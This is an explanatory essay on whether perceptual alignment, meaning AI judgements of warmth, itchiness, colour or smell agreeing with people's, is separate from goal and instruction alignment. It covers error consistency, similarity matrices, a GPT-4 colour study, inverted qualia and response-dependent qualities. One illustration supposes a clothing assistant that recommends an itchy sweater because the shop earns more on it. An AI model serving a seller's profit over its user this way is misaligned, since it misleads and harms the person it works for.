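# Is aligning an AI's perception with human experience a separate problem from aligning its goals and instructions?

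## What the question asks

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people want them to. Most of it concerns what a system aims at (value alignment) and whether it does what a person asks, as the person meant it (instruction following). In the 2020s a smaller group of researchers began to study perceptual alignment, which is how well an AI system's judgements about the physical world, such as how warm a fabric is or how spicy a smell is, agree with the judgements people make using their skin and noses. Some researchers regard this as a separate problem. Others think it is ordinary competence under a new name, or part of value alignment. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "a separate problem" can mean several things.

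*Exploring Human-AI Perception Alignment in Sensory Experiences* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with an example in which ChatGPT suggests a wool sweater on a 16-degree day, and the wearer finds it too warm and coarse. The question is whether ChatGPT can then suggest something cooler, smoother and thinner that is still warm enough. The first suggestion could have been wrong even if the assistant was aiming for the wearer's comfort and following instructions, because it could still have misjudged what wool is like to wear.

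### From the wool to the suggestion

Several stages lie between the wool and the suggestion, and the assistant could go wrong at any of them.

The first step is sensing, or taking in information about the sweater. The wearer does this through skin, while a language model that works only with text relies on what people have written about wool. For example, Zhong and colleagues drew up descriptions of 20 fabrics for an experiment in which an AI system guessed fabrics from people's accounts of touching them. They write that wool retains air and warmth, and that before treatment it has a slightly greasy feel that may irritate the skin. They also describe melton wool, a thick and heavily brushed coat cloth, as "remarkably warm and comfortable". Text can therefore describe both the comfort and the itch of wool.

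The system then converts its input into a representation, an internal code for the information. In a language model this is a long list of numbers, and the model tends to give similar lists to things that people write about in similar ways. The system uses the representation to make a judgement, such as that a sweater will be comfortable at 16 degrees. Its goal determines which judgements matter. An assistant meant to keep the user comfortable will favour garments it judges comfortable, while one meant to sell stock will choose on some other basis. The assistant's action is to suggest a garment.

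An instruction mainly sets the goal. "Find me something to wear today" gives the assistant a task it did not have before. But an instruction is also input, so the assistant has to process its words through the earlier stages too. When the wearer asks for something smoother, the assistant can comply only if it ranks fabrics by smoothness in roughly the same order as the wearer would. This is one reason the question is harder than the sequence of stages suggests. The stages describe what a system does, and a neural network need not have a separate part for each of them.

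### Gabriel's list

What should an AI align with? Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gave an answer that later writers often start from. Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six candidates:

1. Instructions: the agent does what a person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person means it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows that he or she prefers.
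4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and well informed.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is best for the person, objectively speaking.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

The candidates can differ even over a choice of clothes. Giving an expedition parka to someone who asks for "the warmest thing you have" on a mild day follows the instruction but misses the intention. A purchase history full of wool reveals a preference for wool, although the local shop may have stocked little else. The same person might want cotton if she knew how the two compare in spring. Her health might call for a warmer garment than she likes, and her values might rule out wool if she objects to how farmers treat sheep. Gabriel favors values, or more exactly principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept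 as fair.

Perception is not on Gabriel's list. Four years later, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and gave the same six prevailing goals of alignment. Gabriel's omission is a little odd, because he defines artificial intelligence as the design of agents that "perceive their environment" and make decisions in pursuit of a goal. He also notes that systems which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward have one element that defines the goal, the reward signal, and another that predicts how the environment will respond. He therefore separates a system's goal from its predictions about its environment, but doesn't apply that distinction to alignment.

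The absence of perception from Gabriel's list doesn't show that he overlooked it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) points out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the word needs to say what is to be aligned and with what. Gabriel's six items answer the second question, since they are all things on the human side that might guide an agent's conduct. Perception, like behaviour and goals, is primarily an answer to the first.

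Gabriel's second item also leaves some room for perception. He says that to respond to a person's intention, an AI may need to understand things that are independent of the intention, including the culture and practices that give words their implied meaning. How wool feels on a neck could well be one of these things. So a reader who thinks perceptual alignment is just part of understanding what people mean can accept Gabriel's list as it stands.

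### Where the term comes from

Zhong and colleagues define perceptual alignment as "the agreement between AI assessments and human subjective judgments" across vision, hearing, taste, touch and smell. Because both sides of the comparison are judgements, the definition does not require the AI to have sensations or to store information in the way a brain does. And because the human judgements are subjective, a correct physical measurement isn't enough. An assistant could report the sweater's insulation accurately and still disagree with the wearer about whether it is too warm.

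The paper claims that researchers often overlook perceptual alignment, and it describes the problem in two ways. The abstract calls it an "aspect" of aligning a model's behaviour with human intent, while the introduction calls it a prerequisite for broader alignment between people and AI. These words suggest different views of how separate the problem is, because an aspect is part of something larger and a prerequisite has to be in place beforehand.

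The claim that perceptual alignment has been neglected is fair for some senses and weak for others. *VisAlign* (2023) had already presented a benchmark, a standard set of test items, for what it called visual perception alignment between models and humans. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that most earlier work concerned vision, and that other researchers had compared GPT-4's judgements of colour, sound and taste with people's. Zhong's project page, *AI learns to touch*, describes the group as introducing perceptual alignment, but the group's contribution was to add touch and a definition broad enough to cover every sense.

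*Sniff AI* (2024), also from University College London, extended the work from touch to smell. In that study, 40 participants sniffed scents and described them while an AI system tried to guess what they were smelling. In a position paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, *Envision Human-AI Perceptual Alignment from a Multimodal Interaction Perspective*, Zhong and Obrist (2025) argue that aligning AI with human intent has made progress while perceptual alignment remains underexplored. They want researchers to extend the work to touch and smell, and they imagine systems that choose clothes to suit a person's preferences in temperature and texture, or that recreate the sights, sounds and smells of a place. They contrast perceptual alignment with intent more sharply than the textile paper does, and the two sound like related but separate projects, with work on intent further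 along.

Outside that group the uptake is real but thin.

- *Smell with Genji* (2026), on an AI partner for smelling things together, cites the smell study.
- Shiono, Brassard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Alignment with Human Perception*, tested language models and vision-language models on *shitsukan*, a Japanese term for the sensed quality of materials.
- *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) compares people and AI in feeling and aesthetic judgement, and presents this as a contribution to alignment.
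- *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) deals with adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly so as to fool a model. It traces them to a mismatch between human and machine perception, and suggests that solutions might transfer to the alignment of values and intentions, since both require good behaviour across an enormous number of possible inputs.

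The last of these treats perception and values as two problems that share a difficulty, which is a weaker link than Zhong and colleagues' prerequisite.

The term "perception alignment" has no settled meaning, and researchers use it for different subjects. *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) lists it as a keyword for work on matching people's descriptions to images. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses it to mean correcting workers' beliefs about how capable an AI system is.

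### Four meanings of "separate"

Someone who says that perceptual alignment is a separate problem might mean that it is defined differently, that it can fail independently, that it is needed first, or that it needs its own remedy. Each claim needs different evidence, and the sweater example shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

Two problems are distinct in definition if one can say what solving the first requires without mentioning the second. Zhong and colleagues' definition of perceptual alignment appears to meet this standard, since it mentions assessments and judgements but not goals. Whether perceptual alignment falls outside value alignment depends on how broadly one defines value alignment. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), values are misaligned whenever the AI's objectives are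 wrong or the people and the AI have unequal information. The wearer knows how the wool feels and the assistant does not, so the sweater is arguably a value problem under that definition. Jha and colleagues describe similar differences in how researchers use the term. Some call an AI aligned if it reliably does what people want, so they would consider a bad clothing suggestion misalignment. Others reserve "misaligned" for systems that optimise for undesirable effects in the world, and would consider the sweater suggestion an honest mistake.

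Independent failure means that an AI can, in practice, go wrong in its perception, its goals or its handling of instructions while getting the other two right. Suppose three assistants all suggest the same wool sweater. The first aims at the wearer's comfort but misjudges how the wool will feel. The second judges the wool exactly as the wearer does, too warm and too coarse, but suggests it because the shop earns more on it. The third judges the wool correctly and isn't trying to raise the shop's profits, but the wearer asked for the scratchiest cotton in the shop for a costume, and the assistant disregarded the word "cotton".

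Two problems can have different definitions and still always occur together. In geometry, "triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" are defined differently, but every triangle that fits one definition also fits the other. The same could be true of an assistant's perception and goals. If an assistant learned about comfort only from records of which garments people kept and which they sent back, its judgement that a sweater is comfortable and its goal of comfort might both depend on a single learned quantity. In that case, an error in the judgement would also be an error in the goal.

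The claim that shared perception is needed first means that aligning an AI's goals depends on it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) states that "Value alignment stands upon state-representation alignment." State representation there covers more than the senses, but the claim has the same structure as Zhong and colleagues'. In the mild version of this claim, good goals won't produce good results until the AI judges things as people do. In the sweater example, the assistant aims for comfort, but the wearer itches. In the strong version, the AI can't even have the right goal until it judges as people do, because "comfort" picks out one set of garments for the wearer and another for the assistant, so the assistant is pursuing a different goal under the same name.

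On the strong version, sharing a goal requires sharing perception, so no assistant can have the right goal and the wrong perception. Yet that combination was the natural diagnosis of the sweater case. An assistant could still have the right perception and the wrong goal, like the one that is not motivated by comfort and sells wool for the profit margin. But it is inconsistent to hold both that the right goal requires shared perception and that either can fail without the other. The mild version avoids this inconsistency.

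The most practical of the four questions is whether perception needs its own remedy. Zhong and colleagues think it needs several. Each sense, they write, requires its own grounding, representation and evaluation, since a system that is well aligned for sight may still be "blind" to touch. But one remedy can correct faults that arise independently. Suppose the shop asks wearers to rate each suggestion and trains the assistant on the ratings. Wearers would give the itchy sweater a low rating whether the assistant misjudged the wool or favoured profit, and enough low ratings might correct both faults.

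Perception might also need its own remedy without needing to be fixed first. The shop could train its assistant in the spring to put comfort ahead of profit, then in the autumn add a large collection of wearers' reports on how fabrics feel, and the order would do no harm. Conversely, shared perception could be needed first without requiring a special remedy. Larger models trained on more varied data might come to judge wool much as people do, without anyone working specifically on perceptual alignment.

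## Four ways an AI's perception can match a person's

An assistant that comes to judge wool much as people do might match them in any of four ways. First, it might be right about the wool. Second, it might give the answers people give, including their wrong ones. Third, its internal representations might organize fabrics the way people's minds do. Fourth, wool might feel to it as it feels to them. Researchers have separate measures for the first three and no direct measure for the fourth, and success at one often doesn't establish success at the next. Zhong and colleagues define perceptual alignment as the second, but people sometimes use the term for one of the others.

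### Being right about the world

Accuracy is the share of items an observer gets right. Measuring it requires a correct answer established independently of the observer. For a photograph of a cat, that answer comes from the photograph's label. For the sweater, it might come from a laboratory measurement of how much heat the knit holds in.

An accuracy score doesn't show which items an observer got wrong. Two observers who each get 90 out of 100 items right may have missed the same ten items or ten different ones each. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) studied this in *Beyond accuracy* because image-recognition networks had become about as accurate as people on ordinary photographs, and nobody could tell from equal scores whether the networks were doing the task the same way people do.

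AI models and people often make different errors. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 45 vision models 80 filled-in silhouettes to recognise and compared the results with the published answers of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's pattern of errors as closely as the people matched one another's. A system can also match people while being inaccurate, for example if it shares their visual illusions.

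### Agreement, errors included

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which the AI gives the answer most people gave. It works even for questions that have no right answer apart from people's reactions, such as whether a knit is too scratchy for bare skin. On questions that do have right answers, though, agreement can be high just because the AI and most people are both usually right. Two observers who are each 95% accurate must both be right on at least 90% of the items, even if they make their mistakes on entirely different ones.

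Error consistency removes the part of the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos and his co-authors took it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people rating the same things. One scores each answer as right or wrong, counts the items on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and calculates:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

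Expected agreement is how often two observers with those accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. A kappa of 1 means they err on exactly the same items, 0 means their errors overlap only as much as expected by chance, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

Suppose people miss 20 items out of 100 and a model misses 10. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the expected agreement is 0.74. The observed agreement depends on where the model's ten errors fall:

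| Items both miss | Items both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |

The model is 90% accurate in every row. In the first row, all its errors are on cases that people also find hard, while in the last row they are all on cases that people find easy.

Even in the first row, kappa is well short of 1, because people miss ten items that the model gets right, and rearranging the model's errors can't change that. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa can reach 1 only when the two accuracies are equal. It also explains kappa by imagining that one observer copies the other. If a model copies people's result, right or wrong, on a random half of the items and otherwise errs independently at the same rate as people, kappa is 0.5, the share it copied.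 If it instead gets everything in the other half right, it misses about 10 items in 100, all of them among the people's 20. This is the first row of the table, where kappa is 0.62 even though the model still copies half the items. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend testing with items that people get right half the time, because kappa then equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy.

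A model that never errs would have an observed agreement of 0.80 with the people in the example. Its expected agreement would also be 0.80, so its kappa would be 0. A perfectly accurate model therefore can't be consistent with people's errors, and anyone who wants an AI to match people has to decide whether it should also make their mistakes.

The sensible comparison for a model's kappa is the kappa between two people, since people don't agree perfectly with one another either. When Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the average kappa between two people was 0.33. Between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network of the time, it was 0.07. Compared with the 0.33 between people, 0.62 would be remarkably high.

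Kappa is also a noisy measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 test items, and it would be wider with fewer. When they reanalysed two well-known benchmarks, the general gap between people and machines held up, but many of the reported differences between models did not. This is a reason to treat rankings based on 80 silhouettes with some care.

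Kappa also ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. If a person mistakes the silhouette of a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a bicycle, the two count as agreeing, even though most people would find the first mistake understandable and the second bizarre. The simpler measure, the share of items on which the model gives the most common human answer, reflects this difference, so it is best to use both.

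Even when an AI's answers fully match a person's, the two may reach them differently. Geirhos and his co-authors give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures for sorting a list. Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, then does the same within each group. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them in order. Both produce the same sorted list, so the output doesn't reveal which procedure was used. Similarly, an assistant could memorise how people rank 20 fabrics for softness and agree with them on all 20, without internally representing velvet as similar to corduroy. It would then have no basis for ranking a new fabric.

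### Similar representations

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. This is hard to measure because the representations have no common units. For example, nobody can subtract a network's list of numbers for wool from the pattern of activity among a person's nerve cells.

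Psychologists have a way round this, which Shepard and Chipman used in 1970. They compare how wool relates to other things, rather than comparing the two codes for wool. If wool is closer to tweed than to silk for a person, we can check whether the same is true for the model. A match between the two sets of relations is called a second-order isomorphism.

The usual tool is a similarity matrix, a grid that lists the same items along the top and down the side and records in each cell how alike, or how different, two of them are. Four fabrics make six pairs. Here are invented figures for a person who rated each pair from 0 (the same) to 7 (very different), and for a model in which one measures the distance between the two internal codes:

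| Pair | Person's rating | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wool and tweed | 1 | 0.10 |
| Cotton and silk | 3 | 0.35 |
| Wool and cotton | 4 | 0.30 |
| Tweed and cotton | 5 | 0.40 |
| Wool and silk | 6 | 0.50 |
| Tweed and silk | 7 | 0.60 |

The two columns use different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if both columns put the pairs in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. In the example, only two neighbouring pairs are swapped, so the correlation is 0.94.

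The odd-one-out task measures the same relations with an easier question. The experimenter shows three items and asks which one doesn't belong, and the answer implies that the other two are the most alike. If a network turns pictures into lists of numbers, its answer is the item left out of the closest pair of lists. Given wool, cotton and silk, the person in the example would pick wool, because cotton and silk are the closest pair for her. The model's closest pair is wool and cotton, so its answer is silk. They disagree even though their matrices correlate at 0.94, so a high correlation doesn't guarantee the same answers.

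The matrix tests different things depending on how a researcher fills it in. With people, the entries almost always come from what they say or choose, because psychologists infer the mind's contents from behaviour. With a neural network, a researcher can read the internal numbers directly or ask the network and record its replies. A matrix made from replies is evidence of agreement, the second kind of match, about how items relate to each other. Only a matrix made from the internal numbers tests the representation itself.

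Neither a match in representation nor agreement in answers guarantees the other, and a single system can have one without the other. Many models that answer questions about pictures consist of a vision component joined to a language model. Athreya and Malladi found that smaller, openly available models of this type did poorly when they answered odd-one-out questions in words. Similar vision components did better when the researchers tested them by measuring distances between their representations of the images. They conclude that little of the visual organisation reaches the answers.

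Muttenthaler and colleagues collect other results that fit badly with the idea that each kind of match leads to the next. Object-recognition models that perform better often align worse with people's similarity judgements. In one comparison, most of the vision models aligned poorly without adjustment, but stretching and rotating their internal space brought them much closer to people. A natural reading is that the models already stored many of the distinctions people make but weighted them differently. If so, whether two representations count as similar depends partly on how much adjustment one allows before comparing them.

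### Concepts

Concept alignment is closely related to representational alignment, and some researchers use the terms interchangeably. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses the term to mean that AI systems understand the world through the same concepts people use. In one of its examples, an adult pours equal amounts of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one while a young child watches, and the child says that the tall glass holds more. She may see the two levels as well as the adult does, but she lacks the concept of volume, which would tell her that the amount depends on more than height. The two might then find it hard to agree on a fair share of juice.

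Sharing a concept requires less than sharing perception in some ways. One person may think of a red, sweet apple and another of a green, tart one, and they can still talk about apples. But sharing a concept also requires applying it to the right things in new situations. Rane and her co-authors mention an AI that learned to attach the word "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. It would correctly label photographs of wolves in snow, but it would also label a husky in snow as a wolf.

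Comparing representations can only partly show whether an AI shares human concepts, according to Rane and colleagues. A language model may represent "man" relative to "king" much as it represents "woman" relative to "queen", which suggests some human-like structure but doesn't guarantee that the model uses the concepts in a human-like way. In the sweater example, an assistant could represent itchy fabrics as similar without connecting itchiness to whether the wearer will have a shirt underneath.

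### Colour without labels

*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023) compares how people and language models judge differences between colours. It uses ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who were shown pairs drawn from 93 colours and rated how different the two colours looked on a scale from 0 to 7. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then rated every pair on the same scale. In the main experiment, the prompt showed the models no colours and gave only each one's hex code, the six-character label that web designers use. The researchers averaged the ratings over five runs.

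They first correlated the matrices in the ordinary way. GPT-4's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those of people with typical vision, and GPT-3.5's had 0.62. Two controls that used no language model came close to these figures. LAB, a standard formula for the difference between two colours, reached 0.71, and plain distance between red, green and blue screen values reached 0.60. GPT-4's correlation might therefore mean only that it had got the broad families of colour right.

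The researchers' second test was much harder, because it removed the labels. Imagine two maps of the same 93 towns with the names rubbed off. If the distances between the towns are similar enough, one can lay one map over the other and work out which dot is which town. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport does this for similarity matrices. It searches for the pairing of items, possibly a blurred one, that minimises

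Σ (D<sub>ij</sub> − D′<sub>kl</sub>)² Γ<sub>ik</sub> Γ<sub>jl</sub>

Here D<sub>ij</sub> is the difference between colours i and j in the first matrix, D′<sub>kl</sub> is the difference between colours k and l in the second, and Γ<sub>ik</sub> is the weight the method gives to pairing colour i with colour k. The sum runs over all combinations, and it is small when pairs of colours in one matrix are matched with pairs about equally far apart in the other. The researchers restore the labels only after this matching, then count how many colours were matched with themselves.

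| Matrix compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation | Colours matched to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Chance would give 1.1%, or one colour in 93. GPT-4 and the LAB formula had nearly the same correlation, but on this measure they scored at opposite ends of the range. GPT-4's ratings also matched the typical group's far more closely than colour-blind people's ratings did, even though GPT-4 had not seen the colours.

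The result is strong evidence that the two models, which have long since had successors, agreed with people about how colours relate. It also makes it unlikely that GPT-4 simply converted the hex codes using one of the standard colour formulas. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4's internal representations, because the matrix came from the model's answers. Kawakita and colleagues say that they could not inspect its internal codes for colours and that it is unclear whether these resemble people's. When they gave a version of GPT-4 actual patches of colour, the matching rate was slightly lower. They also point out that the participants came from an English-speaking region and the models probably learned mostly from English text, so some of the match may reflect a shared language.

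### Similar experience

If an AI system matched people in both its answers and its internal codes, would red look the same to it as it does to them? Philosophers have long asked this about two people. In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call the violet blue and the marigold yellow and would sort flowers correctly, so Locke thought nobody could ever discover the difference.

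The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* gives a tidier version of this inverted-spectrum thought experiment. The hues form a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. A hypothetical woman, Invert, experiences each object as you would if it had the opposite hue, so ripe tomatoes give her the experience you get from cucumbers. She learned the word "red" from tomatoes and fire engines like everyone else, so she uses it correctly.

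Invert's similarity matrix would be the same as yours. Rotating the color circle by half a turn changes every hue but not the distances between them, so orange objects still look to her halfway between red and yellow ones. She would pick the same odd one out and give objects the same color names. She would match you in accuracy, agreement and the relations between her representations, but differ in what seeing is like.

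Human colour space is lopsided, not a perfectly regular circle, so Invert's reports would differ from ours. Yellows reach their most vivid at a lighter shade than reds and blues do, so Invert would say that the most vivid "blue" was lighter than the most vivid "yellow", and the rest of us would notice. People can also distinguish more steps between blue and red than between yellow and green. Darkening yellow produces brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue is still blue. Palmer, a vision scientist, identified three other inversions that avoid the problem with the vivid yellows, such as exchanging red with green and leaving blue and yellow alone. But the uneven number of steps would probably make that one detectable too.

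Defenders of the thought experiment reply that it doesn't require human colour vision to be symmetrical. Shoemaker suggests a creature that sees only in black, white and grey, whose scale from black to white could be reversed. Block suggests creatures whose range of colour experience differs from ours and lacks its asymmetries. Hilbert and Kalderon argue that every possible space of qualities must be asymmetrical, which would rule out any such creature.

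The label-free colour study is relevant to only part of this dispute. If exchanging red with green left all the distances in people's colour ratings intact, a method that uses only those distances could not distinguish the true pairing from the exchanged one. The method matched 85 of 93 colours, so the ratings are probably asymmetric enough to tell most hues apart. Some inversions should therefore leave a trace in the matrix. But Palmer would say that an observer whose matrix shows no such trace might still have different experiences, because he held that behaviour can reveal how a person's colour experiences relate to one another but not what they are like.

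In *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint* (1999), however, Harrison argues that nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality but stand in all the same relations. If he is right, a complete match in structure would be a match in experience, at least between two creatures that have experiences. Another reply to Palmer, *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), accepts limits of roughly this kind on what outside evidence can show, but adds that the nature of colour experience also depends on relations outside colour, such as red seeming warm and blue seeming cool. On that view, even a perfect match on 93 colours would cover only part of the relevant structure.

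Structure can also match while experience differs among real people. *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* reports an experiment in which people ranked pairs of colours by similarity, sometimes from the names alone and sometimes from the colours themselves. Colour-blind people produced the same colour circle as people with normal vision when they worked from names, but their circle collapsed along the line from red to green when they looked at the colours. They had learned how red relates to green from how other people talk, and could reproduce the relation without seeing it. GPT-4 was in a similar position when it rated hex codes, except that the colour-blind participants could at least see something.

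Invert has experiences, and the puzzle is which ones, but a language model might have none at all and still produce a perfect colour matrix. A mismatch is more informative. The collapsed circle revealed a real difference in what people could see, though only because the experimenters showed them the colours instead of just giving them the names.

Experience can still be a goal for AI design, since an assistant may be able to represent an experience it doesn't have. Experiential alignment is the idea that an AI should capture what things are like for people, beyond the judgements they report. A doctor who has never had a migraine can learn a great deal from patients about what one is like, including things that a pain score leaves out. An assistant might similarly learn that an itchy collar is tolerable for ten minutes and maddening by the afternoon. The philosophers above would disagree about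 whether that counts as knowing what itching is like.

### Two other uses of "experience"

Researchers who study people and AI also use "experience" for two things that don't concern how an AI perceives the world. The first is lived experience, the first-hand knowledge people gain by going through something, along with the emotions, memories and circumstances that come with it. *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, LEAF, under which developers would draw on this knowledge when they design and evaluate AI systems. For example, developers of mental health chatbots would involve practitioners who have spent years dealing with complicated emotional situations. A clothing company that followed this advice might consult people with eczema before it built its assistant. The assistant could well become better at predicting which fabrics they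 can bear, but the framework uses lived experience to inform designers and doesn't require the finished system to match anyone's perception.

In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) study what it is like to use AI, and want researchers to ask "How did it feel?" as well as how well a system performed. In one of their studies, 22 people chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day. In interviews afterward, the participants reread their own conversations, then saw excerpts from other people's, and finally saw the user profiles and conversational goals that had steered Day's replies. Eleven had felt that Day had its own agenda. Participants went on describing Day as wanting things even after seeing the programmed goals. One woman felt that she had "lost [her] bestie" after her Day suddenly lost all record of their conversations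 and switched gender.

These studies concern the user's experience of the AI. A user could enjoy a month with Day and still get useless advice from it about knitwear.

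## When human experience sets the standard

A laboratory can measure how much heat a sweater holds in, and if every wearer guesses a different figure from the laboratory's, every wearer is wrong. Itchiness isn't like that. If a sweater never made anyone itch, on any skin or in any weather, it would be odd to insist that it was itchy all the same. Qualities of this kind give rise to an argument that an AI needs more than good sensors to judge the world as people do:

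1. Some qualities people care about, such as being itchy, spicy or glaring, consist in how things strike people in suitable conditions.
2. A judgement that something has such a quality is right only if it fits those responses.
3. Measuring the object more finely does not secure that fit without data about people.
4. So perceptual alignment requires more than good sensing.

Philosophers call these qualities response-dependent. They have mostly discussed colour, which turns out to be a harder case for the argument than itching.

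### From Locke to Pettit

Locke separated the size, shape and motion of a thing's parts from its colours, smells, tastes and sounds. He called the second group secondary qualities and defined them as "powers to produce various sensations in us" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*). In the passage of his *Essay* that Linguistic DNA reproduces, he compares the scent of a violet with the pain of a cut. Tiny particles cause the scent and moving steel causes the pain, but neither sensation resembles its cause.

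Locke's chapter has been influential but less widely accepted, as Wilson points out in *Primary and Secondary Qualities*. The modern version comes from Mark Johnston, who introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. Pettit (2005) gives the basic pattern in *Response-Dependence Theories*: something is red if, and only if, it would look red under normal conditions. Anyone who has the concept of red is supposed to be able to know this without an experiment. The normal conditions must be described independently, because defining them as "whatever conditions make red things look red" would make the pattern trivially true.

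Johnston (1992), in *How to Speak of the Colors*, spells the idea out more fully. A concept is of this kind if one can know, just from the concept, an identity of the form

quality F = the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C

The response must essentially involve a mental process, so sweating and digesting don't count. For "itchy", the response (R) would be an itch and not a rash, the subjects (S) would be wearers, and the conditions (C) might be an hour of wear against bare, healthy skin.

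Johnston also describes tasting a juicy apricot on a rough sea crossing twenty-five years earlier and feeling sick. He thinks that once he attributed his nausea to the apricot, he knew all there was to know about what its power to nauseate him is, even though he didn't know which chemicals were responsible. Someone who had analysed the apricot could have a full list of its chemicals and still not know that it would nauseate Johnston.

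Philosophers who accept the pattern for red disagree about why it holds. On the dispositional theory that Johnston explored, redness is the power to look red. Pettit sees a difficulty that Johnston had already raised. We want to say that a tomato looks red because it is red, but if being red is just the power to look red, it is unclear whether this explains anything. Pettit prefers to say that "red" names a physical property, such as a particular way of reflecting light of different wavelengths. Human responses explain why the word became attached to that property and not another, since people learned it from things that looked red to them.

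### Is colour physical?

Many physicalists about colour would reject the first step of the argument, at least for colour. In other work, Byrne and Hilbert defend a version of physicalism on which colours are dispositions to reflect light and have nothing essentially to do with perceivers. In *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, they concede that colours might turn out to be powers to look coloured. There might be some well-calibrated perceiver, and some specially revealing conditions, such that a thing is blue exactly when it is disposed to look blue to that perceiver in those conditions. But they deny that anyone can establish this by thinking about the concept of blue or reflecting on ordinary visual experience.

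Their objection has less force against glare. Johnston grants that most colours seem steady. A blue wall doesn't appear to change as the viewer walks past, so its blueness doesn't look like a power to affect viewers. But highlights shift when the viewer moves and disappear in dim light. Glare behaves like a highlight, and a driver who lowers the sun visor to block it doesn't think the road has changed.

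A single physical property shared by all spicy things is also hard to find. Chilli, black pepper and mustard get their heat from different chemicals, but they have a similar effect on the people who eat them. This fits the account in *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008), on which a response-dependent property is the property of having some other property that makes us respond in a characteristic way. The argument requires only that some qualities be like this, so it doesn't depend on colour being one of them.

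Even if the physicalists are right about colour, on Pettit's version of their view human responses would still have settled which reflectances count as red. An instrument could then identify those reflectances without further human judgements. Colour measurement already works much like this. The LAB formula, which did fairly well at predicting people's colour ratings, ultimately rests on experiments from the 1920s in which a small number of people adjusted coloured lights until they matched. Modern instruments apply the results without new human judgements. Touch has no counterpart. *TouchAI*, the journal version of Zhong and colleagues' textile study, contrasts colours, which people can map to numerical codes, with words such as "soft" and "rough", which have no fixed numerical reference.

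### What a finer measurement leaves out

The second step needs the words "in suitable conditions". Byrne and Hilbert describe a green car that looks grey under the artificial light of an underground garage. An AI that agreed with everyone in the garage would be wrong about the car. A sweater may also feel too warm to someone who has just run for a bus. People's ratings are therefore evidence about a response-dependent quality, and a developer can have good reasons to discard some of them.

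A thing can be disposed to do something that circumstances always prevent. An extreme example is a yellow object that would instantly kill anyone who looked at it. Because it never looks yellow to anyone, it may seem not to be disposed to look yellow, but Byrne and Hilbert report that most philosophers think this conclusion relies on an oversimplified idea of a disposition. Similarly, a deadly mushroom presumably has a taste, even though it would be unsafe to ask people to rate it.

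For the third step, suppose the laboratory measures the thickness and stiffness of every fibre in the sweater. Those measurements alone don't show how thick or stiff a fibre must be to make someone itch. To find out, somebody has to put cloth against skin or learn what happened when other people did.

In the textile study, a sensible way of sorting cloth differed from how cloth feels. Silk comes from moths and viscose from wood pulp, yet participants gave silk satin and viscose batiste a similarity score of 9.6 out of 10, the highest of any pair. The language model's internal codes tended to group textiles by type of fibre, such as cotton with linen. This is only indirect evidence about measurement, because the model worked from written descriptions and had no sensors. A machine that measured friction and drape might well have put silk satin next to viscose batiste, but it would still have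 needed information about how much friction matters to people, compared with drape, when they judge whether two fabrics feel alike.

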